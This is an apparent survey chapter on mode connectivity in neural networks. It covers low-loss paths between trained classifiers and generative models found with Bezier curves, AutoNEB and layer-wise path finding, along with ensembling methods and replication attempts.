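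Garipov and colleagues point out that the error on the straight line peaks lower for the two residual networks on CIFAR-10 (80% and 66%) than for VGG-16 (90%), and they take this as a sign that residual networks have more regular loss surfaces. A residual network adds the input of a group of layers back to that group's output. The results for the curves are more mixed. The Bezier curve for ResNet-158 is 2.13 times as long as its straight line, compared with 1.55 times for VGG-16, and it has a small barrier in training loss, while the VGG-16 curve has none. With one pair of networks per design, neither comparison is strong evidence.

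How much the error rises along the straight line also depends on the task. For a fully connected network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, test error on the line reaches only 3.18%, compared with 1.5% at the ends. Training loss on the line rises from 0.018 to 0.657, but stays at or below 0.024 on the Bezier curve.

Later experiments have reproduced the basic result for image classifiers. In 2026, Calatrava and colleagues connected two ResNet-18 classifiers, with test accuracies of 91.68% and 92.44%, with a cubic Bezier curve along which accuracy stayed above 90%.

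### Where the curves are less flat

The clearest exception is the Wide ResNet chain, whose test error spikes to 10.38% while its training loss stays flat. Its training error is zero at every point on the grid, and its average training loss of 0.029 is lower than the loss at either endpoint, so the search had almost nothing left to correct. The Bezier curve between the same two networks peaks at 4.83% test error, so a better path existed than the chain the search returned. This case is a good reason to distrust claims of connectivity based on training loss alone.

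Garipov and colleagues also joined two recurrent networks (networks that read a text one word at a time) trained to predict the next word on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 79 means that the model's uncertainty is about the same as that of an even choice among 79 words.

The two models had test perplexities of 78.7 and 78.9. Perplexity reached 615.7 on the straight line between them and 84.0 on the Bezier curve. In cross-entropy, which is easier to compare with the classifiers' results, the barrier is about 2.05 on the line and 0.06 on the curve, so the curve removes about 97% of it.

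Part of this bump is overfitting. The lowest training perplexity on the curve is 29.8, compared with 37.5 at the ends, so some networks on the curve fit the training text much better than the two models they connect. The curve search can overfit just as ordinary training can, and it trains for extra epochs on the same data.

### Many curves, and shorter ones in wider networks

Two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart, with the ends 50 apart. If both chains were 1.83 times as long as the straight line, like the VGG-16 chain that Garipov and colleagues measured, and each bend was equally far from the two ends, then each half of a chain would be about 45.8 long. By Pythagoras' theorem, each bend would then be about 38 from the midpoint of the line. Two bends in unrelated directions from the midpoint would be about 54 apart. The actual bends were only 29.6 apart,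 so under these assumptions they lie in broadly similar directions from the midpoint, but they are clearly different points.

This similarity is not surprising, because both searches started from the same midpoint and had to repair the same bad networks. Garipov and colleagues expected the bends to be closer together than the ends because of the shared midpoint. The experiment therefore shows little about how many different paths there are. Searches from scattered starting points would show more.

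In another experiment, they varied the width of a network with three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The fully connected layers had 300, 500, 800 or 1,000 neurons, and at each width they trained two networks and a Bezier curve between them. As the layers got wider, the highest training loss on the curve came closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between the two networks.

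Garipov and colleagues say this is because more weights leave more room for the curve to avoid high loss. The trend is consistent with the proofs for wide networks covered in a later section, but we can't tell from four widths of one small design how far it extends.

### Do the curves only exploit symmetries?

Even if these measurements are accurate, they may not reveal much about the loss landscape. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network gives every solution a connected set of copies that compute the same function, and the search may only be moving through such copies.

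The simplest version of this objection fails because separately trained networks compute different functions, so a path made only of symmetric copies cannot join them. For the objection to hold, the path must be able to switch functions at some point without a large increase in loss.

The path through zero weights, described earlier, has such a point, and Garipov and colleagues present it as the trivial case that their own curves must be distinguished from. Its derivation takes only a few lines. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, layer i computes

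oᵢ = Wᵢ·ReLU(oᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ,

where Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and bᵢ its constant terms. Replace Wᵢ by tWᵢ and bᵢ by tⁱbᵢ for some t between 0 and 1, and suppose that the previous layer's output has already shrunk to tⁱ⁻¹oᵢ₋₁. ReLU lets positive factors pass through, so layer i now outputs

tWᵢ·tⁱ⁻¹ReLU(oᵢ₋₁) + tⁱbᵢ = tⁱoᵢ.

By induction, the final outputs of an n-layer network shrink by tⁿ, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

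The loss changes quickly, however. A 16-layer network that scores the correct one of ten labels 10 points above each of the others has a loss of about 0.0004. At t = 0.9 its outputs are multiplied by 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.185, so the lead falls to 1.85 points and the loss rises to 0.88. At t = 0.8 the lead is 0.28 points and the loss is 2.05, not far below the 2.30 of random guessing.

The VGG-16 networks in these experiments have no batch normalisation, so a path of this kind exists between them, and its accuracy would look excellent on a plot. For a network without constant terms, the path is a polygonal chain with one bend, at θ = 0, so the search could return it. The search minimises training loss, so it avoids this path. Training loss never exceeds 0.04 along the Bezier curve between the two VGG-16 networks, so that curve can't be the path through zero.

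Garipov and colleagues also used ensembles to test whether the networks along a curve make different predictions. An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, and it beats its members when they make mistakes on different images. On the path through zero, every network before the zero point gives each image the same top label as the starting network. Averaging any of them with the starting network changes no prediction, so the ensemble's error could not fall until the path passed zero.

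In one test, the network at each point t on a trained curve between two ResNet-164 networks was ensembled with the network at the first end, t = 0. The ensemble's test error began to fall at t ≈ 0.1, and from t ≈ 0.4 onwards it was as low as that of an ensemble of the two ends. The networks on the curve therefore begin to behave differently from the first end soon after leaving it.

A larger ensemble used 50 evenly spaced networks from a chain between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100. Its test error was 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for an ensemble of the two ends alone and 21.01% for an ensemble of three independently trained networks. The improvement over the two ends suggests that the chain contains more than copies of them, since averaging the predictions of more copies should have brought little or no gain.

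A chain with one bend consists of three sets of weights, and the bend is itself a trained solution. The match with three independent networks therefore suggests that the 50 networks hold about as much variety as the three points that define them. Yun and colleagues found something similar with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they added a single network from a Bezier curve to an ensemble of its two ends, the network at t = 0.5 helped most, and adding more networks from the same curve brought no significant improvement.

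Midway along each straight segment of the chain, accuracy hardly changes but the loss rises on both training and test images, because the networks there are overconfident, giving probabilities close to 1 even to some wrong answers. Garipov and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a network's final outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowered the ensemble's error from 21.03% to 20.7%. They describe this as better than three independent networks, but the 21.01% error for those networks appears to have been measured without the same correction, so the comparison favours the chain.

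Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, later confirmed that predictions change along low-loss paths, using a different method of finding them. They divided the straight line between two small classifiers into segments, minimised the training loss at each division while moving only at right angles to the line, and joined the resulting points. The predicted labels changed steadily up to the middle of the path and then stayed constant. This fits the ensemble result, in which the gain was complete by t ≈ 0.4.

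Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, built a path in the same way between two larger classifiers and compared the predictions along it with those of the classifiers at each end. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but agreement with the two classifiers varied. They conclude that the two solutions are different functions even though a low-loss path connects them.

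These experiments rule out paths that consist only of symmetric copies. Symmetries could still contribute to the paths, since a path can change the network's function and rescale its neurons at the same time.

### Fast Geometric Ensembling

Building an ensemble from a curve takes a lot of computation. It requires training two endpoint networks and then the curve, and networks with batch normalisation also need another pass over the training data for each of the 50 ensemble members. Garipov and colleagues therefore designed Fast Geometric Ensembling (FGE), which doesn't use a curve. They reasoned that if low-loss paths lead away from a solution, training should be able to move along the low-loss region without a trained curve to follow. In the ensemble tests, a fairly short move also seemed to be enough to change the predictions.

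FGE trains one network normally for about 80% of the usual time, then repeatedly lowers and raises the learning rate linearly between a high and a low value. The high rate pushes the weights away from where they were, and the low rate lets the loss fall again. FGE saves a copy of the weights each time the rate reaches its lowest value, and these copies form the ensemble. It trains ResNet-164 for 125 ordinary epochs and then 22 epochs in cycles of four. This yields six networks in 147 epochs, compared with 150 epochs for training a single network.

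On CIFAR-100, the six networks together had a test error of 20.2%, compared with 21.5% for one ordinary network trained for the same time. Snapshot ensembles, an earlier method with much longer cycles, reached 20.9%. On ImageNet, five extra epochs lowered the error of a pretrained ResNet-50 from 23.87% to 23.31%.

FGE's advantage depends on whether one compares methods at equal training time, as above, or at equal computation per prediction. An ensemble of six networks takes six times as much computation per prediction as one network. With three times the training budget on CIFAR-10, three independent ResNet-164 networks had a lower error than FGE, 3.77% against 3.98%.

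Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, instead compared ensembles with the same number of networks. FGE did worse than snapshot ensembles, and both did worse than ensembles of independently trained networks. Garipov and colleagues had found FGE better than snapshot ensembles, but the results are compatible because snapshot ensembles use more training for each saved network.

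FGE's networks are also less varied than independently trained ones. Two from the same run disagree on 14.57% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two from separate runs. Consecutive FGE networks are about 7 apart in weight space, while consecutive snapshot networks are about 40 apart.

The success of FGE is rather weak evidence for long low-loss curves between separately trained networks. Garipov and colleagues found that loss and error stayed low along straight lines between consecutive FGE networks, and were even lower between the networks than at them. Straight lines between networks from separate runs pass through networks that do no better than guessing. The curves inspired FGE, but it explores the region around a single solution.

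Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, used this closeness to replace the ensemble with a single network. Their method, stochastic weight averaging, averages the weights that SGD visits late in training with a cyclical or constant learning rate. If the networks are close together, each one's predictions differ from those of the averaged network roughly in proportion to its displacement from the average. The displacements sum to zero, so these differences mostly cancel, and the averaged network's predictions are close to the average of the networks' predictions.

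For a 164-layer network, the averaged network gave the same label as the FGE ensemble on 95.26% of CIFAR-100 test images, while consecutive FGE networks agreed with each other on at most 87.33%. With the same training budget, the averaged network was 79.77% accurate and the ensemble 79.84%, compared with 78.49% for ordinary SGD. The gap was larger for a Wide ResNet, with 81.46% for the averaged network and 82.27% for the ensemble.

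### Ends trained with different recipes

In the curve experiments so far, the two endpoint networks were trained with the same settings and differed only because of randomness. Researchers had reasons to expect that changing the settings would lead to quite different regions of weight space. For example, large batches were thought to lead to sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply nearby, and small batches to flat ones.

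*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* tested this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The reference network used SGD with batches of 100 images, a learning rate that dropped in steps, a normal weight penalty and randomly cropped training images. Six other networks each changed one of these choices or the random start:

- batches of 4,000 images
- the optimiser Adam in place of SGD
- a learning rate that decayed linearly
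- a weight penalty 100 times smaller
- initial weights drawn from a wider distribution
- no random cropping

The search joined the reference network to each of the other six by a chain with one bend. Within a few epochs of training the chains, every point on all six had validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training) almost as high as the ends. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) note in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, a longer version of the same work, that this connects all 21 pairs among the seven networks. For example, a chain with three bends connects the network trained with Adam to the one trained on large batches by passing through the reference network.

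These results count against the idea that each training recipe leads to an isolated valley. They do not refute the distinction between sharp and flat minima, because a connected low-loss region can be narrow in some places and wide in others. The evidence covers one pair of networks per recipe, all of one design, and consists mostly of accuracy plots.

The networks on these chains also overfit somewhat, with low training loss but worse validation results than the networks at the ends. Gotmare and colleagues point out that the search still works when different training recipes produce ends with unequal loss, because it minimises the average loss along the chain whatever the ends are.

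Gotmare and colleagues then used the search to study training with restarts, in which the learning rate falls gradually and then jumps back up. "Snapshot Ensembles: Train 1, Get M for Free" had said that each jump lets the network escape one local minimum and settle in another. Gotmare and colleagues trained VGG-16 this way and saved its weights just before the restarts at epochs 30 and 70, and again at epoch 150. On the straight lines from epoch 30 to epoch 150 and from epoch 70 to epoch 150, the training loss rose far above its values at the ends. With ordinary SGD without restarts, there was no such barrier between epochs 55 and 165.

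The restarts had therefore carried the network across a barrier, as the claim implies. But the search found a chain from epoch 70 to epoch 150 that avoided the barrier, and the training loss was lower at the chain's bend than at epoch 150. The two points were not separate minima, and Gotmare and colleagues conclude that describing restarts as an escape from one local minimum to another is probably an oversimplification.

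## Paths found with the nudged elastic band method

Draxler and colleagues found low-loss paths independently of Garipov and colleagues. They looked for the path with the lowest peak loss instead of a curve with low average loss, and they represented the path as a chain of many networks instead of using a single control point.

### The lowest pass between two solutions

The minimum energy path between the solutions w₁ and w₂ is the path p that achieves

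min over all paths p from w₁ to w₂ of ( max over all points w on p of L(w) ).

The method looks for the path whose highest loss is lowest, as a traveller might choose the lowest pass over a mountain range. The highest point on that path is a saddle point, where the loss falls in both directions along the path and rises to the sides.

Minimizing the average loss and minimizing the peak loss can favour different paths, because a path with a low average can still have a short stretch of high loss. For example, if the loss is 0.05 everywhere on one path, and 0.01 on another except for 2% of its length, where it is 0.5, the second path has a lower average loss but a higher peak.

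Draxler and colleagues approximated the minimum energy path with the nudged elastic band method, which comes from chemistry. For a network with only two weights, a computer could find the path almost exactly by calculating the loss at every point on a fine grid, but no such grid is possible with a million weights.

### A chain of networks between the solutions

When atoms rearrange in a chemical reaction, their energy first rises and then falls. The smallest rise that any path from start to end requires is the activation energy, which chemists use to estimate how fast the reaction goes. *Improved tangent estimate in the nudged elastic band method* (Henkelman and Jónsson, 2000) describes how the method finds the path with this smallest rise. It places typically 4 to 20 copies of the system between the start and end of the reaction, links neighbouring copies with imaginary springs, and moves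 them all toward lower energy together. Draxler and colleagues replace the copies with complete networks, which they call pivots.

Let p₀ and pₙ₊₁ be the two solutions, which stay fixed, and p₁ to pₙ the pivots between them. The simplest approach would be to minimise the sum of the pivots' losses and the energy of the springs,

Σᵢ L(pᵢ) + Σᵢ ½k‖pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ‖²,

where k is the stiffness of the springs. If the springs are weak, the pivots slide down towards the ends and leave the highest stretch of the path with no pivots on it. In the two-weight model, for example, every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a loss of 1. Pivots on the straight line between them would roll away from the peak at (0, 0), and the losses at the pivots would then make the path look lower than it is. If the springs are stiff, they pull the chain straight, so it cuts across high ground on the inside of a bend.

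"Nudging" solves both problems by splitting each force into a part along the path and a part across it. Writing τ for the direction of the path at pivot i, as a vector of length one, the loss moves the pivot in the direction

−(∇L(pᵢ) − (∇L(pᵢ)·τ)τ),

which is the downhill direction with the part along the path removed. The springs act only along the path. The loss can therefore push the chain sideways onto lower ground without disturbing the spacing, and the springs can even out the spacing without straightening the chain.

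Early versions of the method computed τ from both neighbours, and the chain sometimes developed kinks. Henkelman and Jónsson found that the chain is stable only when F < 2CR, where F is the force along the path, C is the curvature of the energy across it, and R is the distance between neighbouring copies. Adding copies makes R smaller, so a chain with enough of them always becomes unstable. On a test surface where the condition allowed at most 12 copies, a chain of 11 settled smoothly, while a chain of 13 developed large kinks before it eventually settled. To prevent the kinks, they pointed τ along the segment to the neighbour with the higher energy, because going downhill from a saddle point leads along the minimum energy path, but going uphill from a minimum will most likely miss the saddle point.

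Draxler and colleagues adopted this remedy but dropped the springs, because they found no single stiffness that worked for different networks and chain lengths. Each iteration instead moves the pivots along the chain to restore the intended spacing, then moves each one a step across the path using the gradient on a random batch. Chemists call this variant the string method. Sheppard, Terrell and Henkelman (2008), in *Optimization methods for finding minimum energy paths*, found the two methods essentially equivalent, so the change probably matters little.

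When no sideways force remains, the gradient is zero at the highest point of the path, but that point is not necessarily the lowest pass.

### Adding pivots where the loss bulges

The method measures the loss at the pivots, but the path also includes the straight segments between them. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) reports an early use of the method on a network with 136 weights. The valleys curved so sharply that the loss halfway between neighbouring pivots was much higher than at the pivots, which made these midpoints useless for plotting the path.

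AutoNEB, the automated version that Draxler and colleagues used, starts with few pivots and adds more where needed. After each training cycle, it measures the loss at nine points on every segment and compares it with a linear interpolation between the losses at the segment's ends. If the measured loss exceeds the interpolated loss by more than 20% of the range of losses along the path, AutoNEB inserts a new pivot where the excess is largest.

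In the two-weight model, for example, a chain can join the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) through one pivot at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). The gradient there is perpendicular to the line between the solutions, so the pivot moves diagonally to (1, 1), where the loss is zero. All three points now have zero loss, but the loss in the middle of each segment is about 0.016. A new pivot placed at the midpoint of the first segment, (1.5, 0.75), moves perpendicular to the segment to about (1.47, 0.68), which is on the zero-loss hyperbola. With a matching pivot on the other segment, the peak loss along the chain falls to about 0.0014. Each further round brings the chain closer to the hyperbola.

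*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* had already used a related search in 2016. It trains a new network from the midpoint of the line between two trained networks until its loss is below a threshold, then checks the straight lines from the new network to both ends and repeats the process on any line where the loss still exceeds the threshold. Lower thresholds required more networks, and on CIFAR-10 the path was far from straight even at 80% accuracy. AutoNEB instead moves all the pivots together, and only perpendicular to the path.

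Draxler and colleagues ran AutoNEB for 14 cycles, totaling 16,000 steps, while lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. On a typical path between two ResNet-20 classifiers, the first four cycles cut the peak loss by a factor of five, and the first cycles at a lower learning rate halved it again. Draxler and colleagues say that finding one path takes about as much computation as training one network. This seems to be the computation per pivot, since 16,000 batches of 512 images amount to about 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 136 for training the network.

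### Replacing bad paths

AutoNEB can settle on a path with a needlessly high peak. Draxler and colleagues deal with this by using the other solutions as stepping stones. Suppose that the path from A to B has a peak loss of 0.03 and the path from B to C a peak of 0.05. Following one and then the other gives a path from A to C whose peak is 0.05. The lowest possible peak between A and C is therefore at most the higher of the two known peaks:

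L*(A, C) ≤ max{L(A, B), L(B, C)}.

The inequality is about peak losses, but it also applies to barriers when the solutions have nearly equal losses, as they do when trained with the same recipe.

They trained ten solutions for each network design, which makes 45 pairs. Joining one solution to each of the other nine already gives an upper bound for every pair. These nine paths form a spanning tree, a network of links that reaches every solution without any loops. The search then improves the tree:

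1. Remove the path with the highest peak, which splits the solutions into two groups.
2. Choose a solution from each group, such that the pair has not been tried, and run AutoNEB between them. If no untried pair is left, put the old path back and leave it alone from then on.
3. If the new path has a lower peak, add it to the tree. Otherwise put the old path back; the next round can remove it again and try another pair.

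For example, suppose A is joined to B, C and D by paths with peaks of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. The search removes the path from A to D and tries B to D, which has a peak of 0.05. This connects A to D through B with a highest peak of 0.05, without retrying the direct path. The procedure ends when every pair has a path or the computing budget runs out. In practice, Draxler and colleagues stopped once the peaks left in the tree were similar.

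### How flat the paths are

The table gives some of Draxler and colleagues' results. "Ends" is the average over the ten solutions, and "peak" is the highest value on each path, averaged over the paths in the final tree. The CNNs are plain convolutional networks, labeled by the number of channels per layer and then the number of convolutional layers.

| Network | Dataset | Training loss, ends | Training loss, peak | Test error, ends (%) | Test error, peak (%) |
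|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 12 × 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| CNN, 48 × 3 | CIFAR-10 | 0.092 | 0.116 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| CNN, 12 × 1 | CIFAR-100 | 1.617 | 1.903 | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
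| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 | 23.7 | 24.6 |

The phrase "essentially no barriers" in the paper's title is relative to the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. Even the highest barrier for a residual network, 0.255 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, is less than 6% of 4.6. But the loss at that peak is about seven times the loss at the ends of the path, so the typical probability the network gives to the correct training label falls from about 96% to about 74%. In ordinary training, ResNet-56 gets below the peak loss at epoch 71 of 136, so the network at the peak has about the same training loss as one halfway through training.

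The ratio can also exaggerate a barrier. For DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-10, the peak loss is about five times the loss at the ends, but both are tiny, and test error rises by only 0.2 percentage points. "Essentially no barriers" describes this case well but is generous for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. A better search might have found a much lower path there, since Garipov and colleagues found a Bezier curve with a barrier of only 0.018 between two ResNet-164 networks on the same dataset. The networks differ, so this is suggestive rather than direct evidence about ResNet-56. Draxler and colleagues also expected to find lower paths with better settings.

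"Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape" reports that the loss peaks along these paths are lower for deeper and wider networks, and higher on CIFAR-100 than on the easier CIFAR-10. It suggests that a network with spare capacity can compensate for a small change in one weight by adjusting many others, so the network can change gradually without a large rise in loss. Earlier work with the same method also found high barriers in a network with three hidden neurons, which disappeared when the hidden layer grew.

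The trend is weaker for barriers than for peaks, because deeper networks also have lower losses at the ends of the path. Widening the one-layer CNN from 12 to 96 channels cuts the barrier on CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to 0.058, but hardly changes it on CIFAR-100 (0.29 and 0.28). Adding a second layer to the 48-channel network cuts the barrier more, from 0.058 to 0.016 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.30 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. The residual networks show no steady trend. On CIFAR-100, the 8-layer ResNet has a barrier of 0.065, lower than any of the deeper ones.

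### Attempts to repeat the search

The search by itself is less reliable than the table suggests. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* reran AutoNEB with the original code and settings for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In four runs, the peak training loss was 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, compared with the published average of 0.032. A faster configuration supplied with the code gave peaks between 1.2 and 4.2.

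The published average includes only the paths kept after the replacement procedure, while the rerun results include every attempt. If half of all attempts succeeded, four failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time, and the successful half of the 45 possible paths would almost certainly connect all ten solutions. Both results can therefore be right, but the reruns make it hard to believe that AutoNEB usually succeeds on the first try.

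The same paper also reports that the curve search of Garipov and colleagues failed to join two independently trained VGG-16 networks; the path it found had a peak loss above 1.15. The paper points out that the training script released in 2018 uses the same random seed by default, so running it twice produces closely related networks. It concludes that the published curves joined such pairs. The script's default does not establish which seeds Garipov and colleagues used, and they describe their networks as starting from different random weights. But the failed search is a reason to repeat the VGG-16 experiment with seeds known to differ.

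Other groups have had more success with the nudged elastic band method. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used AutoNEB to connect Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The loss was often lower along the path than at its ends, but its curvature was higher along the path. They think the pull of neighbouring pivots reduces the noise in each pivot's training, which lets the pivot reach a lower loss.

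Dai and Soljačić (2026), in *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima*, applied the method to networks that describe the quantum state of six electrons. The loss is the energy of the electrons, about 40.8 hartrees (the standard atomic unit of energy) in both of the trained networks. The energy rose by 1.86 hartrees on the straight line between the networks, but by only 0.00072 on the path they found. They report that this was the first pair they tried and that they did little tuning.

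A chain of pivots suits this problem better than a curve with randomly drawn points. Each network generates its own training data by sampling likely electron positions, and the sampling takes many steps to settle when the weights change. A pivot changes slowly, so it can keep its samples, while drawing a new random t at every step would restart the sampling. For the same reason, Dai and Soljačić kept the springs and did not redistribute the pivots.

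### One connected component

Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all low-loss weights form one connected component, but they do not specify the loss threshold, and the conjecture depends heavily on it. The tree for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 connects the ten solutions at a loss of around 0.3. It gives no evidence about whether they are connected at 0.05, just above the solutions' average loss.

The ten solutions are good evidence that most training runs of the same recipe end in one component at the level of the tree's highest peak. If no single component received more than 70% of runs, the chance that ten independent runs would all land in the same one would be at most 0.7⁹, or about 4%. However, ten runs would more often than not miss a separate component that received one run in twenty.

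The conjecture also covers weights that training never reaches, and no sample of trained networks can test that part. It doesn't hold for every network, since Draxler and colleagues themselves describe a tiny network for the XOR function with two solutions that no low-loss path joins.

Later versions of the conjecture are narrower. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* proposes only that solutions reached by SGD lie in one connected low-loss region, whatever their random seeds or training settings, and notes that no existing theory formally supports this. Tian and colleagues limit their conjecture to one small transformer, one task and a loss threshold of 0.0015. This makes it easier to refute, because it would be enough to find two solutions below the threshold and prove that every path between them rises above it.

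## Paths between newer classifiers, language models and generative models

The 2018 searches mostly connected image classifiers such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, trained on small photographs. Researchers have since looked for paths between newer classifiers, image generators, language models and networks that solve differential equations. A quadratic Bezier curve was enough in some cases, but in others the successful searches used thousands of intermediate networks along the path. The largest models in these experiments had almost all their weights in common from the start.

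### Which pairs count as independent

Yongding Tian's group argues in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the 2018 searches do not reliably join independently trained networks. The group counts networks as independently trained only if they were trained to convergence from different random seeds and their neurons were not reordered afterwards. Garipov and colleagues reported a path between two ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, but these do not qualify because both had continued training from the same pretrained network.

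The group also measured how much the default seed in the 2018 training script matters by comparing VGG-16 networks layer by layer. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.45 and 0.98 for two networks with the default seed, and never above 0.08 for networks with different seeds. The group's failed search for a curve was between the networks with different seeds.

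That failure involved only one pair of networks of one design. Simple curves have joined independently trained networks elsewhere, including the ResNet-18 classifiers of Calatrava and colleagues, who see no evidence that three or more control points would improve on their two. But the same kind of curve did much worse between their small vision transformers. I take this to mean that simple curves are unreliable, rather than that they only work between networks that are close together.

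### Moving one group of layers at a time

The group's own method, Low-Loss Path Finding, does not fix the shape of the path in advance. It walks from one solution towards the other and repairs the network after each small step:

1. Move some of the layers slightly towards the target, for example by 0.1% of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale the weights of each layer so that their variance is the same as at the start.
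3. Train the network with SGD until its loss falls below a threshold, or until it reaches a limit on the number of training steps.
4. Rescale again, and save the result as the next point on the path.

The rescaling counteracts the drop in variance that averaging causes. Suppose a layer's weights in the two solutions are unrelated, with mean zero and variance v. A fraction s of the way along the straight line between the solutions, the variance is ((1−s)² + s²)v, which is v/2 at the midpoint. A layer with n weights of mean zero lies at a distance of about √(nv) from the origin, so the midpoint is about 0.71 times as far from the origin as the endpoints are. Rescaling keeps the layer on a sphere around the origin. The shortest route along the sphere between two unrelated solutions is a quarter circle, about 11% longer than the straight line.

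The choice of which layers to move matters most. Moving all of them together is enough for LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, but fails for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The method builds on an earlier finding that there may be no barrier when only one layer changes at a time, even if there is one on the straight line between the two networks. For a Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT), an image classifier that combines convolutions with attention, the search first moves the layers that take in the image and those that produce the label. It then adds the transformer blocks one by one, in the order data pass through them, and finally moves all layers together.

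The group also removed parts of the procedure to see which were necessary. The loss along the path was about 0.04 with the full method, about 0.2 without rescaling and above 4 without retraining. When all layers moved together, the walk ran into a barrier and stopped making progress.

Low-Loss Path Finding connected separately trained networks of the same architecture for ten classifier architectures, including four that became popular after ResNet (MobileNet, ShuffleNet, EfficientNet and RegNet). An earlier version of the paper repeated the search with new seeds 200 times for LeNet-5, 40 times for ResNet-18 and 10 times for CCT, and training loss stayed below 0.1. Each search on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet was run at most three times.

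In the main ResNet-18 experiments, retraining stops when the loss falls below 0.04, and the peak loss along the path is about 0.04, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network. Some paths have higher peaks. The new method joined one pair of CCT networks that AutoNEB had failed to join, but the peak was just under 0.3, far above the loss of a well-trained network. Test loss also rose along the ResNet-18 path in the earlier version.

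Searching for a path between two ResNet-18 networks takes 35,000 steps, and took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The retraining adds up to at least 3,584 passes through the training images, compared with 30 to train one of the endpoint networks. A quadratic curve takes far less compute, so it is still sensible to try one first.

Networks trained with different settings can have layers of different variance, which puts them on different spheres. For these pairs, the group uses a companion procedure that moves one network towards the origin, leaving its normalisation layers alone and lowering the learning rate as the variance shrinks. Gotmare and colleagues had already joined VGG-16 networks trained with different settings, although the group says that earlier methods had not tried this.

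### Image generators and image-text models

In August 2026, Yao and colleagues adapted the layer-by-layer search to two models that are not classifiers. One is a diffusion model trained on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in stages. The other is NanoCLIP, a small model trained on captioned photographs from Flickr30k to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. For each model, they trained two copies from different random seeds and built one path between them.

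The order in which the layers are moved again follows the design of the network. One half of the diffusion model compresses the image and the other half expands it, with shortcuts between matching layers. Yao and colleagues move the outermost layers of both halves first and work inwards. For NanoCLIP, they alternate between two blocks of the image part and one layer of the text part. Compared with following the flow of data, these orders reduced average training loss by only 0.002 for each model.

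Training loss stayed below 0.04 on the diffusion path and below 0.09 on the NanoCLIP path, where training accuracy never fell below 95%. AutoNEB, adapted to the same pairs, had peak losses of 0.17 and 6.69, respectively, and its accuracy on NanoCLIP dropped to 5%. AutoNEB is known to fail on some runs, so one failure per model is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

Yao and colleagues attribute much of their success to retraining with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The evidence is stronger for NanoCLIP, where the loss rose by up to two orders of magnitude with SGD in place of Adam. On the diffusion model, the same change raised the average training loss only from 0.024 to 0.030.

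The comparison may be unfair to SGD, because Yao and colleagues kept the other settings unchanged. Adam divides each update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a learning rate of 0.0001 moves a weight by roughly 0.0001 per step whatever the size of the gradient. SGD multiplies the learning rate by the gradient itself, so with a gradient of 0.01 it would move the weight 100 times less. If SGD ran at Adam's learning rate, its steps may have been too small to repair the network, and a larger learning rate could have closed some of the gap.

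Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks on the diffusion path and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Images from the intermediate networks generally scored worse than those from the two ends, although the training loss was about the same. The loss on test images peaked at 0.15 along the path, compared with about 0.04 at its end.

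### Paths that stop short of the target

The walks by Yao and colleagues do not quite reach the second solution. Each layer's distance from its target fell by at least a factor of ten, but for several layers it never reached zero.

Two parts of the method explain why the walk stops short of the target. Rescaling keeps each layer at its starting variance, so its weights stay on a sphere around the origin. If the target layer's weights are 2% larger, the layer can't get closer to the target than 2% of its own distance from the origin. Retraining can also push the network away from the target after each step. On NanoCLIP, each step covers 0.5% of the remaining distance, so the steps get shorter as the network approaches. If retraining undoes a distance d at every step, the walk stalls 200d from the target, where 0.5% of the remaining distance equals d.

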